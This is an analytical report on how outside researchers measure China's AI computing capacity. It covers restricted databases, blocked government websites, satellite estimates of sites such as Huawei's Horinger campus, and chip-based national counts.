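Local governments eagerly announce their data centres, but often give their size in units that are hard to use. *Beijing-Zhangjiakou, CN* (Berka, John and Flores Soto, 2026), a student project on a large cluster north-west of Beijing, cites provincial sources that put the cluster at 1.72 million servers and 29,100 "P" in 2025. The "P" stands for petaflops, so this is 29.1 EFLOPS, at an unstated precision. The students also looked for public money and found policies that promised loans, funds and cheap electricity, but no subsidy figures for single projects and no verified electricity price for the cluster's data centres.

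News reports and company announcements are good evidence of who is building where. The researcher Andrew Stokols collected them automatically to make the map in Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*, which places Alibaba in one county and Tencent and the landlord Chindata in another county of the same cluster. These sources are weaker evidence of how much has been built. By Stokols's count in 2024, announced projects in the national hubs already amounted to almost 75 per cent of the 400 billion yuan (about $55 billion) of investment that planners expected, but some had not started construction.

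### ByteDance and its landlords

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, is the largest user of Chinese data centres, but it is a private company and publishes no accounts. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the country's completed data centre capacity and rents nearly all of it. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the industry. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu do publish accounts, and their capital spending totalled $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026. But that sum covers chips, buildings and other equipment, so outsiders can't tell from it what any one site contains.

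ByteDance rents data centre space, so its landlords' filings can partly substitute for its own. GDS and VNET, the two Chinese landlords listed in the United States, regularly report how much capacity they have in service and under construction, and how much of it customers use. They also report new orders. Orders from large customers that rent whole halls came to 1.3 gigawatts in the first half of 2026. These filings show the demand for space and power but not the chips, which belong to the tenants. They also leave out most of the market. According to Everlyn and colleagues, GDS and VNET won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026, and several of the largest other landlords have never been listed.

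Companies can also stop publishing regular filings when they leave the stock market. Chindata earns most of its revenue from ByteDance, a dependence it disclosed in the prospectus for its 2020 New York listing. Its regular filings ended when the investment firm Bain Capital took it private in 2023. The three state carriers, which own about a third of national capacity, are listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai but mostly report company-wide totals.

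SemiAnalysis has mapped more than 1,000 facilities belonging to over 60 operators, and identifies the tenants of individual buildings. A foreign firm with enough staff, money and Chinese-language skill can evidently see a good deal. But SemiAnalysis sells the details, so other researchers can't easily check them.

### Closed databases

The owner of a data centre is often a local subsidiary with an unfamiliar name, and analysts use company registers to trace it to its parent. Foreign researchers used to do this through Qichacha and Tianyancha, two commercial databases built on China's official registers. By May 2023, neither had worked outside mainland China for some time, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reports that Qichacha had required a Chinese phone number since April, which made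 it hard to verify reports for the US Congress that had relied on the database.

Other sources closed at about the same time. On 1 April 2023 the academic portal CNKI, which holds an estimated 90 per cent or more of China's scholarly publications, cut foreign users off from theses, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). investingLive's *Access to China economic & financial databases at Wind Information* (2023) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the authorities had also restricted databases of patents and procurement documents. The procurement restrictions matter most for assessing data centres, because tender notices are the documents most likely to identify their chips.

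Reports conflict on how much access foreign users still have to the financial database Wind. The Journal reported that some foreign think tanks and research firms could not renew their subscriptions, but more than ten overseas users told Bloomberg that they had renewed without trouble and had lost access only to the company register.

*China's data crackdown ChatGPT crime* (Schneider and Zhang, 2023) quotes the Journal's report that the campaign to restrict foreign access to databases began in earnest after American research based on public information alarmed senior officials. The think tanks the Journal named included CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, which confirmed that it had received notice of changes to its CNKI access that March.

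Some of these barriers come from law, and others from the way companies and officials apply it. *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, a report by the Berlin think tank MERICS, says that China has required online platforms to identify their users by phone number since 2012, and that its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, began enforcing this strictly in 2021. The rule doesn't require a Chinese number, but Qichacha accepts only Chinese numbers. New rules on sending data abroad took effect on 1 September 2022. IAPP's *China's largest financial data provider restricts offshore access* reports that Wind announced its own limits at the end of that year, after a request from the regulator. In February 2024 MERICS concluded that limits on foreign access were "not defined in a directive or law".

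The law has since come closer to the practice. In 2022 China's cabinet told officials to prevent leaks of state secrets through "data aggregation", the combining of public facts that are harmless separately but sensitive together. A list of every large AI data centre, with its owner and chips, would be an obvious example. In 2024 the Cyberspace Administration, MIIT and two other bodies put this concern into regulations. The regulations give local officials a reason to restrict information, but they are not a general order to block foreigners.

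### Government websites

Tenders, reviews and announcements often appear on local government websites. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tried to open all 13,508 official government sites in November 2025, using home internet connections in 14 countries and regions. Each site got three attempts of up to 15 seconds. The share that loaded was 91 per cent from Shanghai, 66 per cent from Hong Kong, and under half from places farther away, such as the Netherlands and the United States.

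About 10 per cent of the sites deliberately blocked foreign visitors. Another 38 to 40 per cent timed out, which Brussee mostly attributes to poor connections. One request from the Netherlands to a provincial department reached China quickly, then bounced between Chinese routers until it expired. An analyst abroad can't open the page in either case, but one that timed out may load on another day or from another country.

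Local authorities do the deliberate blocking. Anhui province has consistently blocked foreign visitors from its government websites since October 2022, and authorities in Inner Mongolia, Beijing and several other regions block them from some sites. Inner Mongolia has some of the country's largest data centre clusters, and Anhui has another. Brussee argues that central inspectors fail a government website if it leaks secrets but never check whether it opens abroad, so a cautious official loses nothing by blocking foreigners. This would fit the variation between regions, although Brussee acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial.

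Blocking may have spread since. *China's reverse firewall*, a 2026 report from the small outlet California Insider, lists the websites of the ministries of natural resources and of housing, which oversee land use and construction, among those that foreigners can't open. Its testing was much less systematic than Brussee's.

Researchers can get round many of these blocks by connecting through a computer in China, but MERICS, whose report Brussee co-wrote, warns that China's amended anti-espionage law appears to target people who find creative workarounds. In spring 2023 police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of the consultancy Bain & Company, according to Kitco's *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023).

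Some pages also disappear for everyone. MERICS checked 3,863 links to documents that Chinese party and state bodies had posted in 2021, and only 78 per cent still worked two years later. Most of the broken links came from redesigned or unreachable websites. In about 2 per cent of cases, the site still worked but someone had removed the document.

### Maps and military sites

Even with an address, an analyst may look in the wrong place, because digital maps published in China use a coordinate system called GCJ-02, which shifts each point by up to several hundred metres. A mandatory national standard from 2006 requires publishers of navigation maps to distort positions before release. Baidu, which runs one of the most popular map services, adds a second shift. Software can reverse both shifts, but an analyst who forgets to do so may place a data centre on a neighbouring plot.

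Berka and colleagues found blurred areas around data centres on Google's maps, and streets that did not line up with the imagery. Baidu's positions were more accurate locally, but it had little information about specific sites. They had to combine satellite images with policy documents and check each location by hand.

Their project also shows how easily an error can go unnoticed when there is little to check a figure against. They mapped about 550,000 square metres of data centre floor in the cluster and compared it with a Swiss site of 10,000 square metres and 40 megawatts. The cluster is 55 times as large, so at the same power per square metre it would have a capacity of 2,200 megawatts. The students published 121,000 megawatts, the figure you get by multiplying by 55 twice. Scaling by the province's count of 1.72 million servers, against 80,000 at the Swiss site, gives only 860 megawatts.

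Outside analysts cannot see China's military computing capacity. MERICS found that the Chinese government publishes almost no documents on the military, and no public count of data centres or AI chips identifies military sites. American intelligence agencies don't publish their computing capacity either.

### Measuring the gap

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of how much outsiders miss. Its dataset covers about 500 AI supercomputers worldwide, defined as systems of AI chips on one campus with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. An automated search went through more than 20,000 web pages, and a language model extracted names and chip counts. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong.

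To estimate coverage in China, Pilz and colleagues added up the 16-bit performance of the Chinese systems they had found and divided it by IDC's estimate for the whole country:

coverage = performance of the systems found ÷ IDC's national total

| End of year | Systems found, EFLOPS | IDC's total, EFLOPS | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% |
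| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% |

The Chinese systems in the dataset made up between 10 and 20 per cent of IDC's total throughout, but their share doubled in 2024. Their combined performance grew 3.5-fold that year, while IDC's total grew by 74 per cent. Anyone using the dataset to measure China's growth that year would have overstated it by a factor of two.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on the accuracy of IDC's estimate. If China really had 1,000 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, coverage was 15 per cent instead of 20. IDC's figure is close to the official one, which is some reassurance if neither drew on the other. IDC's total also includes chips in systems too small for the dataset, so coverage of AI supercomputers alone was probably somewhat higher.

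The missing 80 to 90 per cent is also unlikely to resemble the part that outsiders can see. The dataset listed about 8,000 of the roughly 310,000 recent Nvidia chips that press reports attributed to ByteDance, or 3 per cent, and none of Tencent's 230,000. It also listed none of the estimated one million H20s in China. At their rated 16-bit speed, those H20s total 148 EFLOPS, as much as all the Chinese systems in the dataset combined. The real omission may be smaller, because some Chinese entries give only a performance figure and could include H20s. Still, multiplying the Chinese data by five or ten would not reliably show who owns what.

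Coverage of American companies was uneven too. Pilz and colleagues' dataset included 43 per cent of Meta's reported H100s, but 5 per cent of Google's and none of Amazon's or Apple's. They judge that overall coverage of the two countries was similar, but could not test this in the same way because they found no reliable total for any country except China. In their data, the United States had 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. If the dataset covered 20 per cent of American capacity and 10 per cent of Chinese capacity, the true ratio would be 2.5 to one, and if those shares were reversed, it would be ten to one.

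Secrecy had not obviously reduced the dataset's coverage of China by early 2025, when the data end. Fewer Chinese systems entered the dataset in 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again in 2024. The dataset contained a plausible training system for about two thirds of the largest Chinese AI models, compared with half of the largest models worldwide. However, China's official total has more than tripled since early 2025.

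### Entries without names

Readers of the public version of this dataset see even less of China than its compilers did. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, the online database that grew out of the project, gives full details of systems elsewhere, but for mainland China and Hong Kong it omits names and links and rounds every value to one significant figure. An entry of 20,000 chips could therefore represent anything from 15,000 to 25,000.

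Epoch AI does this to protect its sources, which are public web pages their owners could edit or delete. It started doing so after reports that coverage by American think tanks had made China less open. Pilz and colleagues withheld their method of finding Chinese systems for the same reason. They cite a report that Chinese websites named in public studies had later been redacted or replaced with malware.

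The precaution is reasonable, but it makes the data harder to check. Rounding errors partly cancel out in a total. Without names, however, outsiders cannot check whether two entries describe the same site, compare an entry with a satellite image or correct a mistake. Epoch AI may give the full data to trusted researchers who request it, but nobody else can verify the Chinese figures.

### Does the asymmetry run one way?

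Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who began translating Chinese writing on AI for a weekly newsletter in 2018, argues that Chinese researchers know far more about Western AI than Western researchers know about Chinese AI. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* summarises his argument that most Chinese researchers can read English and nearly every major Western development is quickly translated into Chinese, while little information travels the other way. This is a data asymmetry, in which one side can observe more about the other than vice versa.

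In McKinsey Global Institute's March 2021 interview *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding said that CSET and others were narrowing the gap a little by translating more Chinese material into English, though on a far smaller scale than translation into Chinese. The interviewer, Michael Chui, had seen the same imbalance at the institute, whose English reports appeared on Chinese social media well before it had finished its own translations.

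Machine translation has become much better since then, so language is now a smaller obstacle than finding the document. Translation doesn't help when a page won't load, and an analyst still has to know which Chinese terms to search for, which bureau would have issued the document and whether "P" means 16-bit or 32-bit performance.

Chinese analysts clearly have better evidence about individual American sites than American analysts have about Chinese ones, because they can read permits, securities filings and local press in a familiar language. American analysts have the advantage on national figures, since the Chinese government publishes totals for AI compute and racks and the US government doesn't. A Chinese official who wants to know how much AI compute America has must rely on private estimates, as an American official does.

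The blocking is mutual. According to Brussee, a range of American government and military websites block visitors from mainland China and Hong Kong.

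## How are single Chinese data centres found and measured from space?

Satellite images have become Epoch AI's main evidence on individual Chinese sites. Chinese officials can block foreigners from a website and companies can delete a page, but neither can take back an image that someone has already bought. Epoch AI names the Chinese campuses in its database of AI data centres, but withholds names in its older list of GPU clusters. Because an image shows only the outside of a building, Epoch AI estimates how much electrical power for computing the cooling equipment can support, then how many chips that power can run, and then how much AI compute those chips provide. The estimate becomes less certain at each step.

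### Finding a site

Most searches begin with a news report or a company announcement. If that names only a city or county, Epoch AI's staff scan the area by eye, according to its *Methodology*, using Google Earth and free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite. Knowing a company's style of building helps. When the staff read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land and recognised the design of the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, such as Amazon and Microsoft campuses near one of Meta's in an Ohio business park.

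In China, a public ceremony can point analysts to a new data centre site. Builders began clearing Huawei's site at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, after an official ceremony in October 2023. VNET announced a signing ceremony with the city of Ulanqab, in the same region, in March 2024, just as the first cleared land appeared in satellite images. An analyst who knows the district and the month can look for bare earth in the free images, even if the local authority has put no permits online.

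Searching without a lead is much harder, partly because satellite images are expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study of one campus in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee. At the lowest price, covering Inner Mongolia's roughly 1.2 million square kilometres once would cost some $18 million. The study, written by a professional imagery analyst, also warns that data centre buildings may look too ordinary to spot unless the searcher already knows where they are.

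### Recognising and dating the buildings

Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. AI servers produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, where it appears as rectangular units with fans on top. The generators are narrow boxes in a row along the building, without fans and sometimes with exhaust stacks. A big flat-roofed building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

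The substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually outdoors and looks like a grey slab with metal frames and transformers. Chinese companies often put it inside a plain rectangular building, with only the cables visible, so an analyst used to American sites could easily overlook it. The Federation of American Scientists includes Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, among its pictures of typical data halls, but leaves a systematic comparison of designs across countries to future research.

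Analysts date construction by comparing images over months or years. Sentinel-2 images have ten-metre pixels, which are small enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Clouds can hide a site, but construction takes so long that missing a few weeks seldom matters.

A series of dated satellite images is also a good way to check developers' announcements. The developer Khazna said on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" of its new data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image from 3 April, which showed unfinished foundations. The frame was not nearly complete until around August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by the phrase, but it also moved the opening date from the third quarter of 2025 to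 December 2026. Chinese local governments have similar reasons to announce progress early, and analysts can check their claims in the same way.

Images are less informative about when a building starts operating, because technicians install the servers after the builders leave. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) dates the opening of each working building to three months after its structure was complete. If the chips arrived late, these dates would be too early, and nothing outside the building would show the delay.

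### From fans to megawatts

The cooling equipment limits how much power the computers can use, since it has to remove all their heat. Epoch AI first identifies the type of equipment. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans, while cooling towers have a few very large ones and cool water by evaporating part of it. Epoch AI fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They predict a unit's capacity from visible features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then lead to power:

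IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment must remove along with the heat from the computers. Peak PUE is the site's maximum total power divided by its maximum IT power, and is usually slightly higher than ordinary PUE. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large technology companies such as Google and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence.

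The first step worked well for a building at Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model's estimate of their total cooling capacity is 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists how much water the towers can handle, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts using standard conversions. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists only 79 megawatts of IT power for each building. Google may have installed far more cooling than the computers need, so an accurate cooling figure doesn't guarantee an accurate power figure.

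Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be as much as double or half the model's prediction, depending on the conditions in which it runs. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. In two checks against known cooling capacities, the model's estimates were nearly exact. In the other checks, mostly against less direct evidence such as chip counts, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the reference data, so these results partly reflect that adjustment. It expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is 71 to 140 megawatts.

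That accuracy may not carry over fully to China. Most sites in the database are American, and the reference cases probably are too. Cooling towers remove more heat in cool, dry air, which Inner Mongolia has for much of the year, so an operator there might cool the same computers with fewer towers than one in a humid American state.

Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes much larger errors. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts. Staff noticed the mistake because that figure was implausible for a building of that size, and the units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. If a similar mistake made the estimate for a Chinese building 50 per cent too high, the result would look reasonable, and there might be no permit to check it against. The method doesn't work at all on some buildings, such as Amazon's standard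 data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips.

### From megawatts to chips

If Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, and of what type, it can calculate power and performance directly. For Chinese sites it usually has to work in the other direction:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

performance = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip

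H100e = performance ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

Server overhead covers the processors, memory and other parts that share a server with the AI chips. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. The last number is the H100's ordinary peak rate at 8 bits.

For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI combines the two overheads into one factor of 1.74, which it takes from an Nvidia system. A 700-watt Ascend 910C therefore needs about 1.22 kilowatts, and 100 megawatts would run 82,000 of them. At 0.76 H100e per chip, they would provide 62,000 H100e. This again assumes that Huawei's servers have the same overhead as Nvidia's.

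The type of chip is mostly inferred too. Epoch AI estimates which chips each company owned at each date and assumes that a new building contains the chips the company had bought about three months earlier. This works fairly well for Google, which fills its buildings largely with its own chips. Chinese internet companies use a mix of Huawei chips, export versions of Nvidia chips and some that reached China in breach of American rules, so the inference is much weaker for them.

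### Huawei's Horinger campus

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied this method to one of the largest AI data centres in China. The campus has western, southern and northern zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, but different amounts of cooling equipment on the roofs. In an image from August 2026, one northern building had three cooling towers and several small chillers, and its neighbour had no visible cooling. The southern buildings had far more. AI servers can use over ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, and so need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out.

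That left four finished buildings, two in the west and two in the south, whose cooling equipment could support 286 megawatts of IT power. Huawei's documents are the main evidence that the computers inside are for AI. They describe "hypernode" servers, which join many chips into one system and are primarily for training and running large models.

Next, Cottier and Bye looked for signs of operation. One image shows what appears to be condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. In others the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear because a satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades have moved in between. Cars outside one of the southern buildings were weaker evidence, since builders drive to work too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates each building from such signs:

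| Building | Operating from | IT power added (MW) | H100e added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (west) | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 | 42 MW, 19,000 H100e |
| 4 (south) | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 | 87 MW, 41,000 H100e |
| 5 (south) | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 | 170 MW, 81,000 H100e |
| 2 (west) | December 2026 (estimate) | 46 | 23,000 | 216 MW, 104,000 H100e |
| 6 (south) | February 2028 (estimate) | 135 | 37,000 | 351 MW, 141,000 H100e |

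The dates are those of the images, so a building may have started some weeks earlier. Building 2 had shown no sign of operation, so Epoch AI relied on a local government notice that the builders had completed an acceptance filing around 23 September, then allowed three months for installing servers. Building 3 is only planned, and a second phase of up to 50 buildings has been reported but not confirmed.

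Epoch AI's publications list the campus at 170, 286 and 351 megawatts, and all three figures are consistent. The cooling in the four finished buildings could support 286 megawatts if every rack were full. Epoch AI assumes that about 76 per cent of the racks are occupied, which reduces this to roughly 216 megawatts. Excluding Building 2, which isn't yet running, leaves 170 megawatts. Adding Buildings 2 and 6 gives the 351 megawatts projected for 2028.

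No one has published an occupancy rate for the campus itself. The 76 per cent is a reported figure for the whole Horinger New Area, a development district where other companies also have data centres. At full occupancy, the three working buildings would have about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000, and at half occupancy about 53,000. The campus's true rate could be higher than 76 per cent, because Huawei makes its own chips and might fill its flagship site before others, or lower, because Building 5 had only just opened in August and may still have been filling up. The share of racks in use may also differ from the share of power in use, because some racks use much more power than others.

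Cottier and Bye inferred which chips the site uses from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. On that basis, the first building has a mixture of 910Cs and older 910Bs, and the later ones have only 910Cs. They estimate a total of about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for their combined performance. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, of which Horinger would have taken around 11 per cent. The central estimate is therefore consistent with Huawei's production, but half or twice as many chips would also have been possible.

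Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators from Huawei's new Ascend 950 series, a figure Epoch AI lowers to 76,000 to allow for occupancy. Those 76,000 would add 37,000 H100e, or just under half an H100 each, which is less than the 910C's rating. The campus's power use would double, but its AI compute would rise by only 74 per cent. The H100e scale leaves out memory and networking, so it may undervalue the new chip.

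Epoch AI also gives a cost of $6.4 billion for the working part of the campus. It calculated this by multiplying 170 megawatts by $38 million per megawatt, the rate it uses for sites everywhere, so the figure isn't evidence of what Huawei paid.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 7 per cent of the AI compute of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee, which they rank first in the world. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts of IT power. A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic has slightly more, at 1,037 megawatts.

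Colossus 2 has about 5.6 times as much power as Horinger but about 14 times as much compute, so it gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) reached a similar figure from the hardware alone. Nvidia's leading system of the time did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per watt as Huawei's system of 384 910Cs. If China used these chips in a campus with as much power as Colossus 2, it would have only about two fifths of Colossus 2's AI compute.

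The 7 per cent figure is only a rough comparison of the two sites. Even if the estimate for Colossus 2 were exactly right, Horinger's confidence interval would put the figure anywhere between 3 and 12 per cent. At 12 per cent, Horinger would still be far behind Colossus 2, and Cottier and Bye expect it to remain so until at least 2028.

### Compute per megawatt at other sites

VNET's campus in Ulanqab has more power than Horinger and, by Epoch AI's estimates, about 50% more compute. Alibaba's Zhangbei has almost the same power as Horinger but far less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026). The table compares them with two American sites.

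| Site | Chips assumed | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 189 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| VNET Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 557 |
| Google Omaha | four generations of Google's TPU chips | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Colossus 2 | not needed for this estimate | 946 | about 1.1 million | about 1,200 |

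Horinger and Ulanqab should have nearly the same ratio, because Epoch AI assumes almost all the chips at both are 910Cs. The few 910Bs at Horinger explain only a small part of the difference. The rest comes from the calculation, which uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts per 910C at Ulanqab and nearly 1.6 in Horinger's newer buildings, so the images are not evidence that VNET's site is more efficient.

Epoch AI also doesn't describe any discount for empty racks at Ulanqab. Multiplying by Horinger's 76 per cent would reduce the estimate from 123,000 to about 93,000 H100e, which is less than Horinger should have once Building 2 opens, so it isn't clear which campus has more AI compute. Cottier and Bye say only that Ulanqab and another Huawei site, at Wuhu in Anhui province, are likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

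Google's lead at Omaha comes almost entirely from one new building. The two that opened in 2024 have 88,000 H100e on 158 megawatts, or 557 per megawatt, the same as VNET's 2025 buildings at Ulanqab. The third has about 1,400 per megawatt because Epoch AI assumes that it contains newer chips. Its opening date of 30 June 2026 is also an estimate, based on an image taken in May that showed little work left to do.

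The figure for Zhangbei is low because the H20 has limited arithmetic speed, a measure ChinaTalk considers a poor guide to the chip's value for serving models. The figure also depends heavily on the assumption that Alibaba filled the site with H20s. If the buildings instead held 910Cs at the same density as Ulanqab, their capacity would be 94,000 H100e, nearly three times the current estimate, but they would look the same from above.

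Inner Mongolia's official total for computing capacity provides a rough check on the two largest estimates. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) gives the total as 363 EFLOPS in August 2026 but doesn't state the precision. At 16-bit precision, the chips that Epoch AI assumes for Horinger and Ulanqab would provide about 82 and 122 EFLOPS, together 56 per cent of that total. This share is possible but high for two campuses in a region with so many data centres, so Epoch AI's estimates may be too high or the official total may miss some capacity.

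### What images cannot show

Landlords' sites are especially difficult because an image can't identify the tenant. Epoch AI names ByteDance as the tenant at Ulanqab but marks this as "speculative". Naming the wrong tenant can lead to assuming the wrong chip, and so to a wrong estimate of compute. ByteDance has bought many Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's. Ulanqab's 221 megawatts would provide only about 42,000 H100e with H20s at Zhangbei's density, and about 152,000 with H100s. The images support the power estimate far better than any of these compute estimates.

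Researchers disagree about how useful satellite images are for measuring data centres. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because analysts could hardly tell from them how many chips a site had, what type they were or how much power they used. The Federation of American Scientists study also says that the chips can't be seen, but that the images provide an independent check on construction and a basis for broad estimates of capacity. It reports that Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. Estimates with that range can distinguish a 50-megawatt building from a 300-megawatt one, but are too imprecise for comparing two similar sites.

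In images taken before the roof goes on, the floor layout can occasionally show where the builders plan to put rows of racks, which gives another estimate of capacity. An analyst needs a clear image from the right few weeks, though, and an empty row doesn't show what equipment the owner will install.

Utilisation is even harder to see. A turning fan shows that the cooling system is on but not how hard the computers are working, and analysts can't measure a fan's speed from a still image. Thermal images could help. Epoch AI sometimes uses ones taken by drones, but foreign analysts can't realistically fly drones over a Chinese campus. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, records heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests testing such images on working data centres. A warm roof would show that computers were using power, but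 not whether they were training a model or waiting for data.

Satellite searches miss most small sites. Epoch AI's threshold for its database is roughly 100 megawatts of IT power at full size, though it accepts smaller sites outside the United States. An AI data centre with 10,000 910C chips needs only about 12 megawatts and could occupy part of an ordinary office or industrial building. Many of the 52 sites that the Chinese ministry counts as having more than 10,000 accelerators may therefore be too small to recognise from above.

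### How much of China the database covers

Epoch AI began its database with 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 16 September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 3 December the estimate had risen to 46 per cent, still with a wide margin of error.

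Few of the sites are Chinese. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) counted three among more than 60 in the summer, and by November Epoch AI had entries for at least four: Horinger, Ulanqab, Zhangbei and Wuhu. That is a tiny part of the 1,000 or more facilities of all kinds that Everlyn and colleagues track. Epoch AI's size threshold doesn't explain the small number, because it is lower for foreign sites, which should have favoured China.

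Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei together have computing power equivalent to an estimated 236,000 H100s. That is roughly 9 per cent of China's official total for September 2026, which was equivalent to about 2.6 million. If Wuhu is counted as equal to Horinger, the share rises to 12 per cent, about a quarter of the share of world compute that the database covers. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs before ranking Horinger among the largest sites, so they are unlikely to have missed many campuses of that size. If the official total is roughly right, most of China's AI compute is in smaller data centres or in large ones that Epoch AI has not yet measured.

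## How much AI compute does China have, counted by chips?

The Chinese campuses that Epoch AI has measured from space hold roughly a tenth of the official national total. Analysts estimate the whole stock without relying on the ministry by adding up the chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled in, made or rented. In a detailed count published in April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100e, with 90 per cent confidence in a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

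| Component | H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | about 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia's and AMD's filings, sales estimates |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulations based on press reports and court cases |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports, sales estimates |
| Offshore compute | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Known clusters abroad, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
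| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The ends of the total range are almost exactly the sums of the ends of the four component ranges. Adding them this way assumes that the four estimates are either all too low or all too high. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and a rough calculation gives a 90 per cent range of about 2.2 to 4 million. The wider range may still be safer because the components share some sources of error. For example, all four depend on the H100e scale and on guesses that no formula captures.

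### Legal imports and Chinese chips

Legal imports are the most certain part of the count because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies that report their revenue from China. Since late 2022, Nvidia has also mostly sold China chips designed only for that market. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the Epoch AI dataset of estimated sales and shipments that ChinaTalk used for many of its figures.

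About 1.5 million of the roughly 2 million legally imported chips are H20s, but they supply only 224,000 H100e, less than half of the compute. The 116,000 H800s that Nvidia sold in the year before October 2023 supply more than half as much compute as the H20s, with a thirteenth as many chips. The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide before the first American controls and ChinaTalk had to estimate China's share. It estimated 198,000 chips, or 62,000 H100e. If the true number were twice as high, the national total would rise by only 2 per cent.

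ChinaTalk left out pending orders for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which regulators were holding up at the time. It also did not subtract chips that had worn out, although the oldest A100s were almost six years old by then.

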